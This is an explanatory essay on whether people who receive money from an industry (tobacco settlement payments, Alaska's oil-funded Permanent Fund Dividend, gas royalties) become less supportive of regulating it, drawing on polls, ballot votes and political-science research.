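# How receiving benefits from an industry shapes public support for regulating it

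## What counts as a benefit, and why it might change views on regulation

Industries pay many people who neither work for them nor buy from them. Oil companies pay royalties to landowners, casinos pay taxes that legislatures reserve for schools, wind developers pay villages near their turbines, and Alaska sends each eligible resident a yearly cheque from a fund built from oil revenue. Political scientists and economists study whether such money makes people less willing to support regulating the industry. The question now applies to artificial intelligence, because several proposals would pay the public a share of AI companies' profits.

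The *source industry* is the industry whose activity or profits pay for a benefit. A *recipient* is the person, organisation or community that receives it. A *restriction* is a rule that limits what an industry may do, such as a minimum distance between oil wells and houses, or a compulsory safety test. A tax makes an activity more expensive but leaves the company free to continue it, so it does not count as a restriction.

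### The tobacco states and the Philip Morris bond

In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered the cigarette maker Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for deceiving smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, and it warned that it might then miss a payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. The payment was due under a 1998 settlement that requires tobacco companies to pay the states every year in perpetuity, including roughly $206 billion by 2025, according to the Washington State Attorney General. Philip Morris paid the largest share. The attorneys general of 37 states, whose offices had won the settlement, asked Byron to lower the bond, the Los Angeles Times reported in *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*.

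Governments in 17 states had sold some $19 billion of bonds that relied on the tobacco payments, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*. Byron reduced the appeal bond a day before the payment was due, and Maine's Attorney General, Steven Rowe, announced that Philip Morris would pay on time. About $20 million of Maine's $40 million had been at stake.

Although the states backed Philip Morris on the appeals bond, their attorneys general also told the company that they would sue if it missed the payment, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Nor did the money stop states from restricting smoking. *Smoking ban policies and their influence on smoking behaviors* cites Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures showing that the number of states with comprehensive smoke-free laws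 rose from 0 at the end of 2000 to 26 at the end of 2010. One likely reason states treated the two issues differently is that the bond threatened half of a state's payment at once. A state's own smoking ban hardly affected its payment, because the settlement ties payments to nationwide cigarette sales and divides them among the states in fixed shares.

The case concerns officials and a court bond, so it cannot establish what ordinary people think about regulation. But it suggests that "the recipients sided with the industry" is too coarse to be useful.

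### The argument in five premises

The claim that benefits make people tolerant of an industry usually appears as common sense. Written out, it needs all of the following:

1. Recipients notice the benefit.
2. They trace it to the source industry.
3. They expect the proposed rule to shrink it.
4. They weigh that loss above the harm that the rule would prevent.
5. They act on the result, by voting, lobbying, speaking up or at least telling a pollster.

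If all five premises hold, support for the restriction falls among recipients. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and the failures compound. If, for illustration, each premise held independently for 80% of recipients, all five would hold for only about a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

People may not even notice that they have received a benefit. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012), a review of how government programmes shape public opinion and participation, reports research by the political scientist Suzanne Mettler on Americans who get help through the tax code, such as credits for child care or college tuition. Many do not recognise this help as a government benefit.

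Campbell's literature usually considers whether recipients connect a payment with the government. To trace the money to an industry, they must take the further step of recognizing that companies fund the payment, even though the government often issues it. Someone who credits the legislature with a payment may fiercely defend it against the legislature without thinking about what a safety regulator does.

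### Who gets the money, and what moves it

Benefits differ in who receives them. Some go to everyone, such as a *dividend*, which here means a regular cash payment to every eligible resident from a public fund or levy. Others go to a few people, an organisation or a place. Benefits also differ in how closely they rise and fall with the industry's output, which matters at least as much for the argument.

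| Benefit | Usual recipient | What makes it rise or fall |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend from an invested public fund | Everyone eligible | Mostly financial markets; the industry's output only slowly |
| Royalty | A few owners of land or minerals | Price and volume of what the site produces |
| Earmarked tax | A public service, such as schools | The industry's sales, and what legislators do with the rest of the budget |
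| Grant or sponsorship | An organisation | The company's discretion |
| Payment to a host community | A place | The contract, often a fixed sum as long as the project runs |
| Shares | Their owners | Expected future profits |

*Earmarking* means reserving revenue from one source for a specific purpose. Host communities often get money through a *community benefit agreement*, a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or services to people near a project.

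A royalty is a percentage of sales, so a rule that halves a well's production halves the royalty cheque. If the industry instead pays into an invested fund, the same rule might not change residents' dividends for years. Share prices can drop on the day a legislator announces a bill, long before the rule costs the company anything.

### Benefit times exposure

The size of a benefit therefore tells only half the story. The other half is *exposure*, the share of a recipient's benefit that a given rule would remove. On self-interest alone, a recipient opposes a rule if

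benefit × exposure > value to that person of the harm avoided.

A hypothetical resident receives $1,000 a year from an industry's current revenue. Regulators propose a safety test that would delay some production and cut her payment by 5%, so her exposure is 0.05 and her loss is $50. The test would also lower her yearly risk of a $40,000 accident loss from 0.5% to 0.3%. That reduction is worth 0.002 × $40,000, or $80, so she comes out $30 ahead and should support the test. She would break even at an exposure of 0.08, since $80 is 8% of $1,000.

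Suppose instead that the proposal is to halt all production for a year. Her exposure is 1, so she loses the full $1,000. Even if the halt removed the accident risk entirely, she would gain only 0.005 × $40,000, or $200, so she should oppose it. She can therefore consistently support one restriction and oppose another while her payment from the industry stays the same.

Exposure can also be negative, when a rule would raise the benefit. For example, a rule might close every oil well within half a mile of a house. A landowner who earns $20,000 a year in royalties from one of those wells would lose all of it, but one who earns the same amount from a well farther away might gain, because less oil would reach the market and the price would rise. A 2% price increase would raise the second owner's royalties by $400 a year, which would give that owner a selfish reason to vote for the rule.

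A person whose income comes partly from a tax on an industry has a reason to want the tax raised, even though she also has a reason to keep the industry running. Suppose the government raises the tax rate that funds the first resident's $1,000 payment by a tenth, and production falls by 2% in response. Her payment rises to 1.10 × 0.98 × $1,000, or $1,078. If her payment were still calculated at the old rate and the rest of the revenue went elsewhere, she would lose $20.

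All these quantities are the recipient's beliefs, which may be wrong. Companies have an interest in making exposure look large, as Philip Morris did when it linked a bond in one Illinois county to the budgets of 46 states.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

Suppose researchers find that recipients "resist regulation". They could mean any of four things.

*Defending the payment* means fighting to keep the money coming, whoever provides it. The attorneys general did this in 2003, when their brief gave tobacco prevention as a key reason for cutting the bond. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids replied sourly in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* that only four states were then funding prevention at the CDC's recommended minimum.

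Opposing a tax also does not necessarily mean opposing a restriction, as polls of smokers show. Smokers are not recipients in the sense used here, but they have an unusually clear stake in tobacco policy. Gallup found that 83% of American smokers opposed higher cigarette taxes meant to discourage smoking. In another Gallup poll, 57% of smokers called the growing restrictions on smoking in public places justified, while 39% called them unjust discrimination.

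Some of that gap probably comes from the wording. A smoker can agree with restrictions in general without giving anything up. When Californian smokers were asked about a specific ban, in the bars where many of them smoked, 72% disapproved and 25% approved, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bar Smoking Ban Gets Wide Backing*. The results were similar for a proposed Californian tobacco tax, which 75% of smokers strongly opposed and 17% supported, according to California Healthline's *Field Poll Finds Voter Support for Tobacco Tax Increase Is Slipping*. People may well accept restrictions more readily than taxes, but a fair comparison would have to ask the same people about equally concrete proposals.

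*Staying silent* is the outcome researchers most easily overlook, because nobody announces it. Campbell describes several programmes whose recipients never mobilised. The American law on family and medical leave gives workers twelve weeks off without pay, but few can afford to use it, and no group has formed to protect or expand it. The federal government's general revenue-sharing grants of the early 1970s were too small to win support from the states and cities that received them, and the programme ended with little opposition. Similarly, a recipient who would lose $50 because of a rule may dislike it but not write a letter opposing it.

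### What research on self-interest has found

In *Self-Interest in Americans' Political Opinions* (1990), David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the survey evidence and concluded that a person's material stake in a policy usually does little to predict whether they support it. Party, ideology and feelings about social groups, which this literature calls symbolic attitudes, predict support far better. Lau and Heldman found the same pattern in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 in *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009). Symbolic attitudes predicted views on guaranteed jobs and national health insurance much better than self-interest did.

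Sears and Funk allowed for exceptions where the stakes are large, clear and certain, and tobacco is the best-known one. Donald Green and Ann Gerken, in *Self-Interest and Public Opinion Toward Smoking Restrictions and Cigarette Taxes* (1989), found that smokers and non-smokers disagreed sharply about both restrictions and taxes, although the two groups are otherwise not far apart politically. Smokers can easily see how a smoking ban would affect them. Few people who receive money from an industry can tell so easily how a rule on that industry would affect them, because they would first have to work out what it does to output, then to revenue, then to their own payment.

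*When Self-Interest Matters* (Chong, Citrin and Conley, 2001) reports an experiment inside a national survey on Social Security reform, the tax deduction for mortgage interest and health benefits for domestic partners. Respondents were randomly given one of three introductions, which steered them towards different considerations. They followed their self-interest more when their stake was clear or when the question had prompted them to think about personal costs and benefits. A prompt about society as a whole weakened the effect of self-interest but didn't remove it. People with small stakes relied more on their values. These results suggest that a campaign against a restriction would be more effective if it told recipients what they stand to lose, preferably in dollars.

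The timing of a policy also affects how much self-interest shapes people's views of it. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* (2010) reports an experiment about a fictitious rise in tuition fees. People's finances better predicted their views when the rise was due soon, while their values were the better predictor when it was far off. A restriction that would cut payments in ten years should therefore meet less self-interested resistance than one that would cut them next spring.

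Some researchers dispute that self-interest has only a weak effect on political views. Weeden and Kurzban make this case in *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes* (2017), and Gerber and colleagues (2017) concluded that earlier work had underestimated the role of economic self-interest in views on immigration. Housing is a good example. In survey experiments, the political scientist Clayton Nall found that liberal homeowners were barely more likely than conservative ones to support dense building. Messages about homeowners' own interests lowered support further, and messages about the gains to poorer families barely made up for it. A house is most families' largest asset, so this fits the rule that self-interest matters more when the stakes are large and visible. It also shows that ideology may do surprisingly little to restrain self-interest when the stakes are large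 enough.

### Do programmes create their own defenders?

The central idea of research on *policy feedback* is that a policy changes the politics that come after it, often by creating a *constituency*, a group of people ready to vote, lobby or speak for the policy because of what it does for them or for others. The standard example is Social Security, the American public pension. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group, and Campbell credits the programme with helping to make them the most active. It gave them money, free time and a reason to follow politics, and it gave interest groups an identity around which to organise them. Older Americans also defended the programme when politicians threatened it.

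Campbell's review also lists features that make this more likely. The benefit is large, lasting, visible and easy to trace to its source, and recipients live near each other or can easily find each other. Duration matters because students, for example, leave college before a campaign for cheaper loans could help them, whereas pensioners keep receiving their pensions.

By these standards, recipients should defend a yearly cheque that arrives for life more strongly than a one-off grant. But the pensioners in Campbell's account were defending their pensions. To defend an industry, recipients must also believe that restricting it would threaten their cheque, and policy feedback theory alone gives no reason to think they will.

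There is better evidence that benefits change what people do than that they change what people think. In 2003 Congress added a prescription drug benefit to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and gave private insurers a larger role in it. Campbell and Kimberly Morgan compared older people who joined the new plans with those who did not, before and after the change. They found no shift in views on government responsibility for health insurance or on privatisation elsewhere. Yet the drug benefit did gain a constituency that defended it. A payment from an industry could likewise lead people to defend the payment without changing their opinions of the industry.

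### Concern for society

The main alternative to self-interest is *sociotropic concern*, which means judging a policy by its effect on society rather than on oneself. Even weak concern for others can matter. In the earlier example, the resident gains $30 from the safety test. If a million other people each gain $30 too, and she values a stranger's dollar at only one hundred-thousandth of her own, their $30 million is worth $300 to her, ten times her own gain. This may partly explain why self-interest so often appears to have little effect in surveys, since on most issues a person's own stake is tiny compared with the public's.

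Sociotropic concern does not always favour regulation, though. A teacher may oppose limits on casinos because she thinks the schools need the revenue, even if she has no financial stake herself. Her survey answers would look the same as those of a teacher who opposes the limits because she fears for her salary.

The two motives are also hard to separate in principle, because voters may watch the national economy as the best available guide to their own prospects. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet, whose 1981 article brought the term "sociotropic" into the study of voting, warned that sociotropic voting "may be totally self-interested" (quoted in Prosser, Larner and Fernández-Roldán Díaz, *Self-interest, Sociotropy and Social Policy*).

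In their own experiment, Prosser and colleagues found evidence of both motives. They told 3,041 people about an invented 10% rise in the British state pension, and randomly set the household income limit for receiving it at £14,999, £29,999 or £49,999. People who would qualify liked the plan more than people who would not. The difference shrank as the limit rose, which suggests that those left out minded less when the plan included more people. If this carries over to payments from industry, a dividend for everyone might win support for reasons beyond personal financial gain, although, again, liking a dividend is different from liking the industry that funds it.

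### What a convincing study needs

Researchers can test the argument by comparing support for a proposed rule among people who receive an industry's money and people who do not, but any difference may be due to *selection*. People who already favour an industry are more likely to sign a lease, buy shares, take a grant or move to an oil town, so their views may have led them to the money rather than the money changing their views.

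Party loyalty can also make a benefit seem to change people's views when it doesn't. Suppose 80 of 100 recipients belong to a party friendly to the industry, compared with 40 of 100 non-recipients. In both groups, 75% of party members and 25% of everyone else oppose the rule, so the payment has no effect. Yet 65 of the recipients oppose the rule, compared with 45 of the non-recipients. This 20-point gap exists only because more of the recipients belong to the party.

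The best remedy is to compare people whose benefits differ for reasons unrelated to their opinions. In *Carving Out*, Haselswerdt (2020) used the age limits that politicians often write into reforms. Some plans to cut Medicare spare people above a certain age, and a hypothetical student debt scheme excluded people who were too old. People just on either side of an age limit belong to much the same group and share most of its loyalties, so a difference in their views points to self-interest. Haselswerdt found such a difference in both cases. For an industry's payments, the equivalent would be a lottery for the money or a boundary that nobody chose with politics in mind.

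Researchers have to ask about a particular restriction, separately from the payment and any tax, and ask recipients how much they think they would lose under it. Otherwise, if a study finds no effect, it will be unclear whether money doesn't sway people or whether they didn't think the restriction threatened their payments.

When no lottery or boundary determines who benefits, researchers usually compare recipients with non-recipients of the same party. In the invented example, this correctly removes the false gap. But if years of payments have drawn people towards the party that protects the industry, this comparison also removes part of the effect being studied. Recording people's party and their views on the rule before payments begin is much safer.

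## Cash dividends for everyone: the Alaska Permanent Fund

In October 2026, Alaska began sending nearly 600,000 residents $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,000 is the Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD), which the state has paid every year since 1982 from a fund that began with oil money. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim it. Children qualify too, so a family of four could expect $4,800 in 2026.

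Alaska's fund was the only one of the world's scores of sovereign wealth funds (investment funds owned by governments) that paid a dividend, according to *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017). Some proposals to share the profits of AI companies use it as their model. By Campbell's criteria, the dividend should attract strong defenders. There is good evidence that Alaskans defend the cheque and the fund that pays it, but much weaker evidence that the dividend makes them defend the oil companies that filled the fund.

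### From oil wells to a yearly cheque

*The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith 2011) traces the fund to regret over how the state spent its money from oil leases. After the giant Prudhoe Bay oil field was discovered on state land in 1968, the state sold drilling leases for $900 million, about seven times its annual budget. Legislators spent all of it before oil began to flow in 1977, and many Alaskans thought they had squandered it. In 1976 Alaskans voted two to one to create the Permanent Fund.

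Money gets from an oil well to a resident in four steps:

1. Oil companies pay royalties to the state, which owns the land they drill on.
2. The state puts at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and bonuses into the fund. The constitution requires this, in a clause that appears in the minutes of the Alaska Senate Finance Committee (2021).
3. A state corporation invests the fund around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies.
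4. Legislators may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, the capital that produces them. Part of the earnings pays for the dividend.

The rule does not cover taxes on oil production. Goldsmith estimated that the required deposits came to about a tenth of the state's oil revenue, which left the rest for legislators to spend.

Until 2016 the dividend followed a formula. The state averaged the fund's earnings over the last five years, took half, and divided it equally among everyone eligible:

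dividend = ½ × (five-year total of earnings ÷ 5) ÷ number of recipients.

Suppose the fund earned $2 billion, $3 billion, $1 billion, $4 billion and $2.5 billion in successive years. The average is $2.5 billion and half of that is $1.25 billion, so 625,000 recipients would get $2,000 each. (The law actually uses 21% of the five-year total, which is slightly more than the average.) If the fund had earned $1 billion less in the final year, the dividend would have dropped by only $160, because averaging spreads the effect of a bad year over five years of dividends.

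The state followed the formula for 34 years. The price of oil fell from $113 a barrel in 2013 to $39 in 2017, by Marks's figures, and the state had a $4.3 billion budget but only $1.2 billion of revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which the Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) calls the first cut in the programme's history. Residents got $1,022 instead of more than $2,000, as the Juneau Empire reported in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued and lost. The court treated the dividend as ordinary spending, which legislators must approve and a governor can veto.

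Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators have decided how to split that between residents and government. Kaznacheev (2026), who strongly favours the dividend, complains in the Cato Institute paper *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* that this brought back the political discretion that the formula had kept out. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment of about $1,000 was the lowest ever.

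By October 2026 the fund had reached $91.9 billion and had sent the state $3.8 billion in a year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). Nearly 600,000 dividends of $1,000 cost about $600 million, roughly a sixth of the $3.8 billion, so government now gets most of the money.

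### What a rule on oil would cost each resident

Suppose a new restriction stopped so much drilling that the fund missed a deposit of $500 million. Such a rule would be drastic. At 25%, it implies $2 billion of lost royalties, and the largest required deposit of the 1980s, the decade when Alaskan production peaked, was $421 million in Goldsmith's table. If the fund returns 5% and the state pays out half, each of 600,000 residents would lose

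$500 million × 0.05 × ½ ÷ 600,000 ≈ $21 a year.

That is about 2% of the 2026 dividend, so a resident's exposure through the fund is around 0.02. If legislators kept to the 2026 split and paid out only a sixth, the loss would be about $7. One percentage point of investment return on the fund's $91.9 billion is worth $919 million, nearly twice the missing deposit, so a purely self-interested Alaskan has more reason to worry about the world's stock markets than about Prudhoe Bay.

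The loss would recur every year and grow if the rule stayed in force. After ten missed deposits, each resident would be about $208 a year worse off. But few people would notice a loss that grows by $21 at a time, especially when the dividend already changes by hundreds of dollars for other reasons.

Lost royalties would reduce dividends much faster through the state budget. Of the $2 billion lost, the fund would have received only $500 million. The other $1.5 billion would have paid for schools, roads and the rest of government. If legislators covered a third of that $1.5 billion by cutting the dividend, each resident would lose $833 in the same year, forty times the loss through the fund. Exposure would rise from 0.02 to 0.83. A rule with a twentieth of the effect would cost each resident about $1 through the fund and $42 through the budget.

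Something similar happened in 2016, although falling oil prices caused it. Oil revenue can also rise quickly. When war in the Gulf pushed up prices in 2026, forecasters expected the state to receive an extra $1 billion over two years, Kaznacheev reports. Schools were due $115 million of the surplus (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

How much Alaskans think they would lose from a rule on oil therefore depends largely on what they expect politicians to do. If the rule reduced state revenue, legislators could cut services, raise taxes or spend savings, and leave the dividend alone. A resident who trusted the state to follow the law had little reason to fear a restriction under the old formula, but she has had more reason since 2016, even if her cheque is smaller.

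### Hammond's "militant ring"

Jay Hammond, a fisherman and bush pilot who was governor from 1974 to 1982, designed the dividend after several failures, which he described in a memoir published in *The Governor's Solution* (Moss 2012). As manager of a small borough on Bristol Bay in the 1960s, he proposed a 3% tax on fish catches. Outsiders took nearly all the fish, so they would have paid nearly all the tax. The borough would have invested the proceeds and given every resident shares that paid dividends. Voters rejected the tax twice, the second time by a bigger margin. "All people could hear was the word 'tax'", he wrote. They accepted it only when he offered to abolish the property tax on their homes.

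As governor, Hammond tried again with natural gas. The legislature passed two bills, one doubling the state's tax on gas production and the other giving residents a $150 income tax credit on the condition that the first bill passed. He later found that almost nobody remembered the credit, much as Mettler found that many Americans overlook help that comes through the tax code. He decided that next time he would send everyone a cheque.

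The dividend has at least succeeded in getting attention. Shops compete for the money every autumn, and local media cover how people spend it. In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, White (2026) passed on a financial adviser's suggestion to spend a third, save a third and splurge with the rest.

Hammond, who designed the dividend, wanted it to create a "militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. He also hoped that a sense of ownership would make Alaskans support "healthy" development of their resources and resist the unhealthy kind. Healthy projects had to be environmentally sound, have majority support, pay their own way and bring the greatest benefit to all the people. He applied such tests himself, turning down a petrochemical plant because it would have needed a yearly subsidy of $240,000 per job.

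In 1999, Governor Tony Knowles held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's income to help balance the state budget, and 83% of voters said no. According to Goldsmith, the question covered only income left over after the state had paid the dividend and protected the fund against inflation. Hammond, who campaigned for a no vote, thought people feared for their dividends anyway, because the plan put no limit on what politicians could take. Legislators already had the legal power to spend the money, but they were nervous enough to ask voters first.

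Hammond also pointed to a second oil fund, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, which receives settlements from disputes with oil companies and pays no dividend. Legislators are supposed to repay what they take from it. When Hammond was writing, between 2003 and 2005, they had repaid nothing, and the reserve had shrunk from several billion dollars to about $2 billion. The Permanent Fund kept growing, and legislators even added $7 billion to it that the law did not require.

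This comparison makes the dividend look somewhat more protective than it was, because the constitution locks up the Permanent Fund's principal, whereas the reserve exists to be spent in bad years. Marks also points out that Norway has built a fund worth about twice as much per person as Alaska's without paying any dividend, although Norway kept its other taxes when the oil money arrived. Dividend recipients may have protected Alaska's fund from politicians, but at a high cost. Marks calculated that the $21 billion Alaska had paid out by 2016 would have grown to $80 billion if it had stayed invested.

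Defenders of the dividend eventually lost. The 2016 veto that cut the dividend stood, and in 2018 legislators began using Permanent Fund earnings every year to help pay for state government, which 83% of voters had opposed in a 1999 advisory vote.

### Paying tax to keep the cheque

In the spring of 2017, soon after the first cut to the dividend, the pollster Paul Harstad surveyed 1,004 Alaskan voters by telephone for the Economic Security Project, a group that promotes research on unconditional cash payments. Interviewers asked whether, if the state could no longer afford its current services, people would prefer to "keep the dividend program and collect income taxes" or to end the programme and not collect them. Harstad took the question from a 1984 University of Alaska survey of 1,014 adults.

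The share of surveyed Alaskans who would have ended the dividend fell from 71% in 1984 to 36% in 2017, according to Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states prefer a basic*. Only half of the 2017 sample was asked this question, but the margin of error for about 500 people is roughly four points, far too small to explain a 35-point drop.

Other differences between the surveys matter more. The 1984 survey sampled adults, while the 2017 survey sampled voters. In 1984 the dividend was two years old, and the state had abolished its income tax only four years earlier. The imagined shortage was set at the end of the 1980s in the first survey and about 2020 in the second, by which time a shortage was no longer hypothetical. The sponsor also had an interest in the answer, though the wording looks fair. Still, the shift fits policy feedback theory well, because people who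 had received a cheque for decades had come to treat it as theirs. In Harstad's *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (2017), 79% agreed that dividends were an important source of income in their community, up from 48% in 1984.

Harstad also asked half the sample to choose between halving the dividend and each of several other ways to raise revenue. Respondents preferred a sales tax to the cut by about two to one, and higher fuel taxes by about four to three. Their strongest preference was for scaling back tax credits for oil and gas companies, which they chose over the cut by about four to one.

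That result doesn't fit the expectation that recipients will side with the industry that funds their benefits. When Alaskans had to choose between the payment and the companies behind it, most chose the payment. But the wording of the question favored that choice. Interviewers mentioned "one billion in tax credits that were given to oil and gas companies" and did not mention that companies might drill less in response.

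### Two votes on taxing oil

Alaskans have voted on a similar choice twice. The oil companies argued their side in both campaigns, and voters sided with the industry each time. Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Measure 1, North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)* covers both campaigns.

The first vote was on a 2013 law that changed how the state taxed oil profits. The old tax rate started at 25% and rose by 0.4 percentage points for every dollar of profit per barrel above $30, up to 50%. The new law set a flat rate of 35% and added a credit of $5 a barrel. The old rate passed 35% when profits exceeded $55 a barrel, so above that level companies paid a lower rate under the new law even without the credit. Opponents forced a referendum in August 2014, and 52.7% of voters kept the law. The industry's side had raised $14.22 million, and its opponents had raised $488,090.

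In 2020 campaigners tried to raise taxes on the three biggest fields on Alaska's North Slope. Their plan would have raised the minimum tax from 4% of the oil's value to between 10% and 15%, depending on the price. Voters rejected it by 57.86% to 42.14%. The campaign against the plan raised $20.94 million, or about $105 for each vote it received, and five oil and gas companies gave 94% of that money. Supporters raised $1.66 million.

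The prospect of a larger dividend could have given voters a reason to support the tax, but the measure did not promise to share the revenue among residents, and its opponents disputed that the money would last. Supporters expected the tax to bring in an extra $1 billion a year. Shared among 600,000 residents, that would be about $1,667 each, more than the whole 2026 dividend.

Both sides told voters they were protecting the dividend. Supporters wrote in the official election pamphlet that dividends could last only if Alaskans got a fair share of their oil. Three Republican legislators replied that revenue would rise at first but fall sharply within a few years as companies invested elsewhere, which "puts your PFD at tremendous risk".

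Which side was right depends on how far production would have fallen. Suppose the state collects 12.5% of the oil's value in royalties, on top of the 4% minimum tax. Raising the tax to 10% would lift its total share from 16.5% to 22.5%. Production would then have to fall by about 27% before the state lost money, since 22.5 × 0.73 ≈ 16.5. The dividend could therefore give voters a selfish reason to vote yes if they expected a smaller fall and trusted legislators to pass on some of the gain, or to vote no if they expected a collapse.

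This may also explain why the ballot results differed so much from Harstad's survey. His respondents compared an oil tax with a certain loss of half their dividend. Voters in 2020 heard two contradictory forecasts of how the tax would affect their dividend, one of them from a campaign with nearly thirteen times as much money as the other side.

### Other reasons to side with the oil companies

Even an Alaskan who never received a dividend would have had reasons to oppose higher oil taxes, most obviously to protect jobs. Goldsmith estimated that oil production accounted, directly and indirectly, for a third of the state's jobs. For someone who earns $60,000, an extra 1.7% chance of losing a year's pay is as costly as losing a $1,000 dividend, so workers could reasonably care far more about their jobs than about their dividends.

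Alaskans also pay no state income tax. The state repealed it in 1980, and when Goldsmith wrote, Alaska was the only state with neither a personal income tax nor a general sales tax. Oil revenue made up the difference. People who want to keep Alaska free of these taxes have a reason not to drive out the oil companies, but they also have a reason to make the companies pay more. Senator Wielechowski took the second view in 2020, when he refused to consider a sales or income tax until the state had fixed its oil tax. He was also one of the people who had sued to restore the full dividend after the 2016 veto, so he both defended the payment and opposed the industry.

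Party loyalty probably also contributed. Alaska leans Republican, and the serving legislators Ballotpedia quotes against the 2020 tax were Republicans. The two Democrats it quotes, one serving and one former, supported the tax.

The effect of advertising is hard to judge from fundraising totals. In 2014 the industry's side outraised its opponents by 29 to 1 and won by about five points. In 2020 it outraised them by less than 13 to 1 and won by nearly sixteen points. Money may have helped both times, but the industry's side won by more when its fundraising advantage was smaller. The 2020 vote also took place during a pandemic and after a crash in oil prices, and the industry's side used both as arguments against a new tax.

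The two votes also provide little evidence about support for restrictions. Neither was about limiting where or how companies could drill, unlike a Colorado vote on the distance between wells and houses.

Hammond wrote that most Alaskans endorsed oil development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, a protected area in the north-east of the state, because they thought oil did "a pretty good job" of passing his four tests. Marks thinks Hammond was right to expect the dividend to promote healthy development. But neither compared people who received the dividend with people who did not, and oil jobs and the lack of a state income tax would be expected to produce the same support for drilling.

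None of this evidence isolates the dividend's effect on people's views of the oil industry. Nearly every Alaskan receives the same amount, so the state has no natural comparison group. Goldsmith made the same complaint about research on the dividend's economic and social effects.

Researchers could get around the problem in three ways. The dividend changes from year to year, mostly because of financial markets and political decisions, so they could test whether support for drilling rules falls after a large cheque. They could compare newcomers who just missed the residency deadline with those who just met it, although the first group would expect a cheque the following year. They could also compare attitudes towards different industries. When Hammond was writing, he complained that mining, timber and fishing had paid nothing into the fund. If the dividend makes people protective of its source,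 it should make them more lenient towards oil wells than towards mines. If it mainly makes them feel like owners of the state's resources, they should treat both about the same.

### Do dividends make people politically passive?

A payment could also help an industry without changing anyone's opinion of it, by making people less interested in politics, as *rentier theory* predicts. Economists use "rent" for the income a resource yields beyond what it costs to produce. A government funded by oil rents has little need to tax its citizens. People who pay no tax have less reason to ask where public money goes, and the government can spend some of the rent on keeping them content. On this theory, the last premise of the argument about benefits would be false for recipients, because they would not act on their opinion of a rule, whatever it was.

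Alaska seems a likely place for this to happen, since it pays residents a dividend and has no income tax. Hammond thought the two worked in opposite directions. He wrote that repealing the income tax cut "the cord that attaches the public's purse to the fingers of politicians", and he counted his failure to veto the repeal among his greatest regrets. The dividend was meant to restore that connection, because politicians who wasted the fund would be wasting the money for everyone's dividends. Moss similarly argues that countries that have just found oil should pay citizens a dividend and also tax them, since people who pay no tax have little incentive to hold a government to account.

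Goldsmith was less sure that the dividend helps. He wrote that the cheque was some Alaskans' only connection with the state government, and that the dividend and the lack of personal taxes together weakened the sense of community that comes from choosing and paying for public services. A generation had grown up with the dividend without necessarily knowing why it existed.

The evidence favours Hammond, at least on voting. The state pays most dividends about a month before election day, and their size varies. James, Rivera and Smith (2025) used this variation as a natural experiment in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*. Increasing the dividend by 10%, or about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect was strongest among the young and the poor, and survey data suggested that the money made people less apathetic.

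Higher turnout is only one kind of engagement, since someone can vote in every election and never look at an oil company's safety record. It is also unclear why turnout rises most in elections for governor. It may be because governors have so much power over the dividend, as Walker showed when he halved it.

The effect could help or hurt an industry. The extra voters are mostly people with little money, to whom $1,000 matters more. In Harstad's survey, at least half of the women with family incomes below $50,000 said that dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. Such voters have a strong reason to vote against a politician who cuts the dividend, but not necessarily against one who restricts drilling.

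## Royalties, jobs and tax revenue where oil and gas are produced

Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend based on years of investment returns, so the payment depends only indirectly on oil production. In most other oil and gas regions, people benefit more directly. Owners of mineral rights collect royalties, workers earn wages, and local governments tax the wells to help pay for schools and roads. These benefits reach fewer people than a universal dividend, but they are often much larger, and they shrink soon after drilling stops. If money from an industry makes people oppose restrictions on it, the effect should be easier to see in these regions than in Alaska.

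### How the money reaches people

Clark, a farmer in Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, grew up in a family that had to save for new shoes. After gas companies arrived, his royalties paid for a $40,000 barn, and he said his bills were all paid (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2018).

Clark can collect royalties because private citizens own most underground minerals in the United States. In most other countries the government owns them, according to *Importance of Mineral Rights and Royalty Interests for Rural Residents and Landowners* (Fitzgerald 2014). A company that wants to drill leases the rights, usually by paying the owner a signing bonus and then a royalty on what the well produces. Average royalty rates ranged from about 13% of sales in Ohio to 21% in Louisiana.

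Lease bonuses in Louisiana's Haynesville Shale rose in a single year from a few hundred dollars an acre to between $10,000 and $30,000, according to *Voter Preferences and Political Change* (Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan, 2015). At the top price, the owner of a square mile would have received $19.2 million before a well produced anything.

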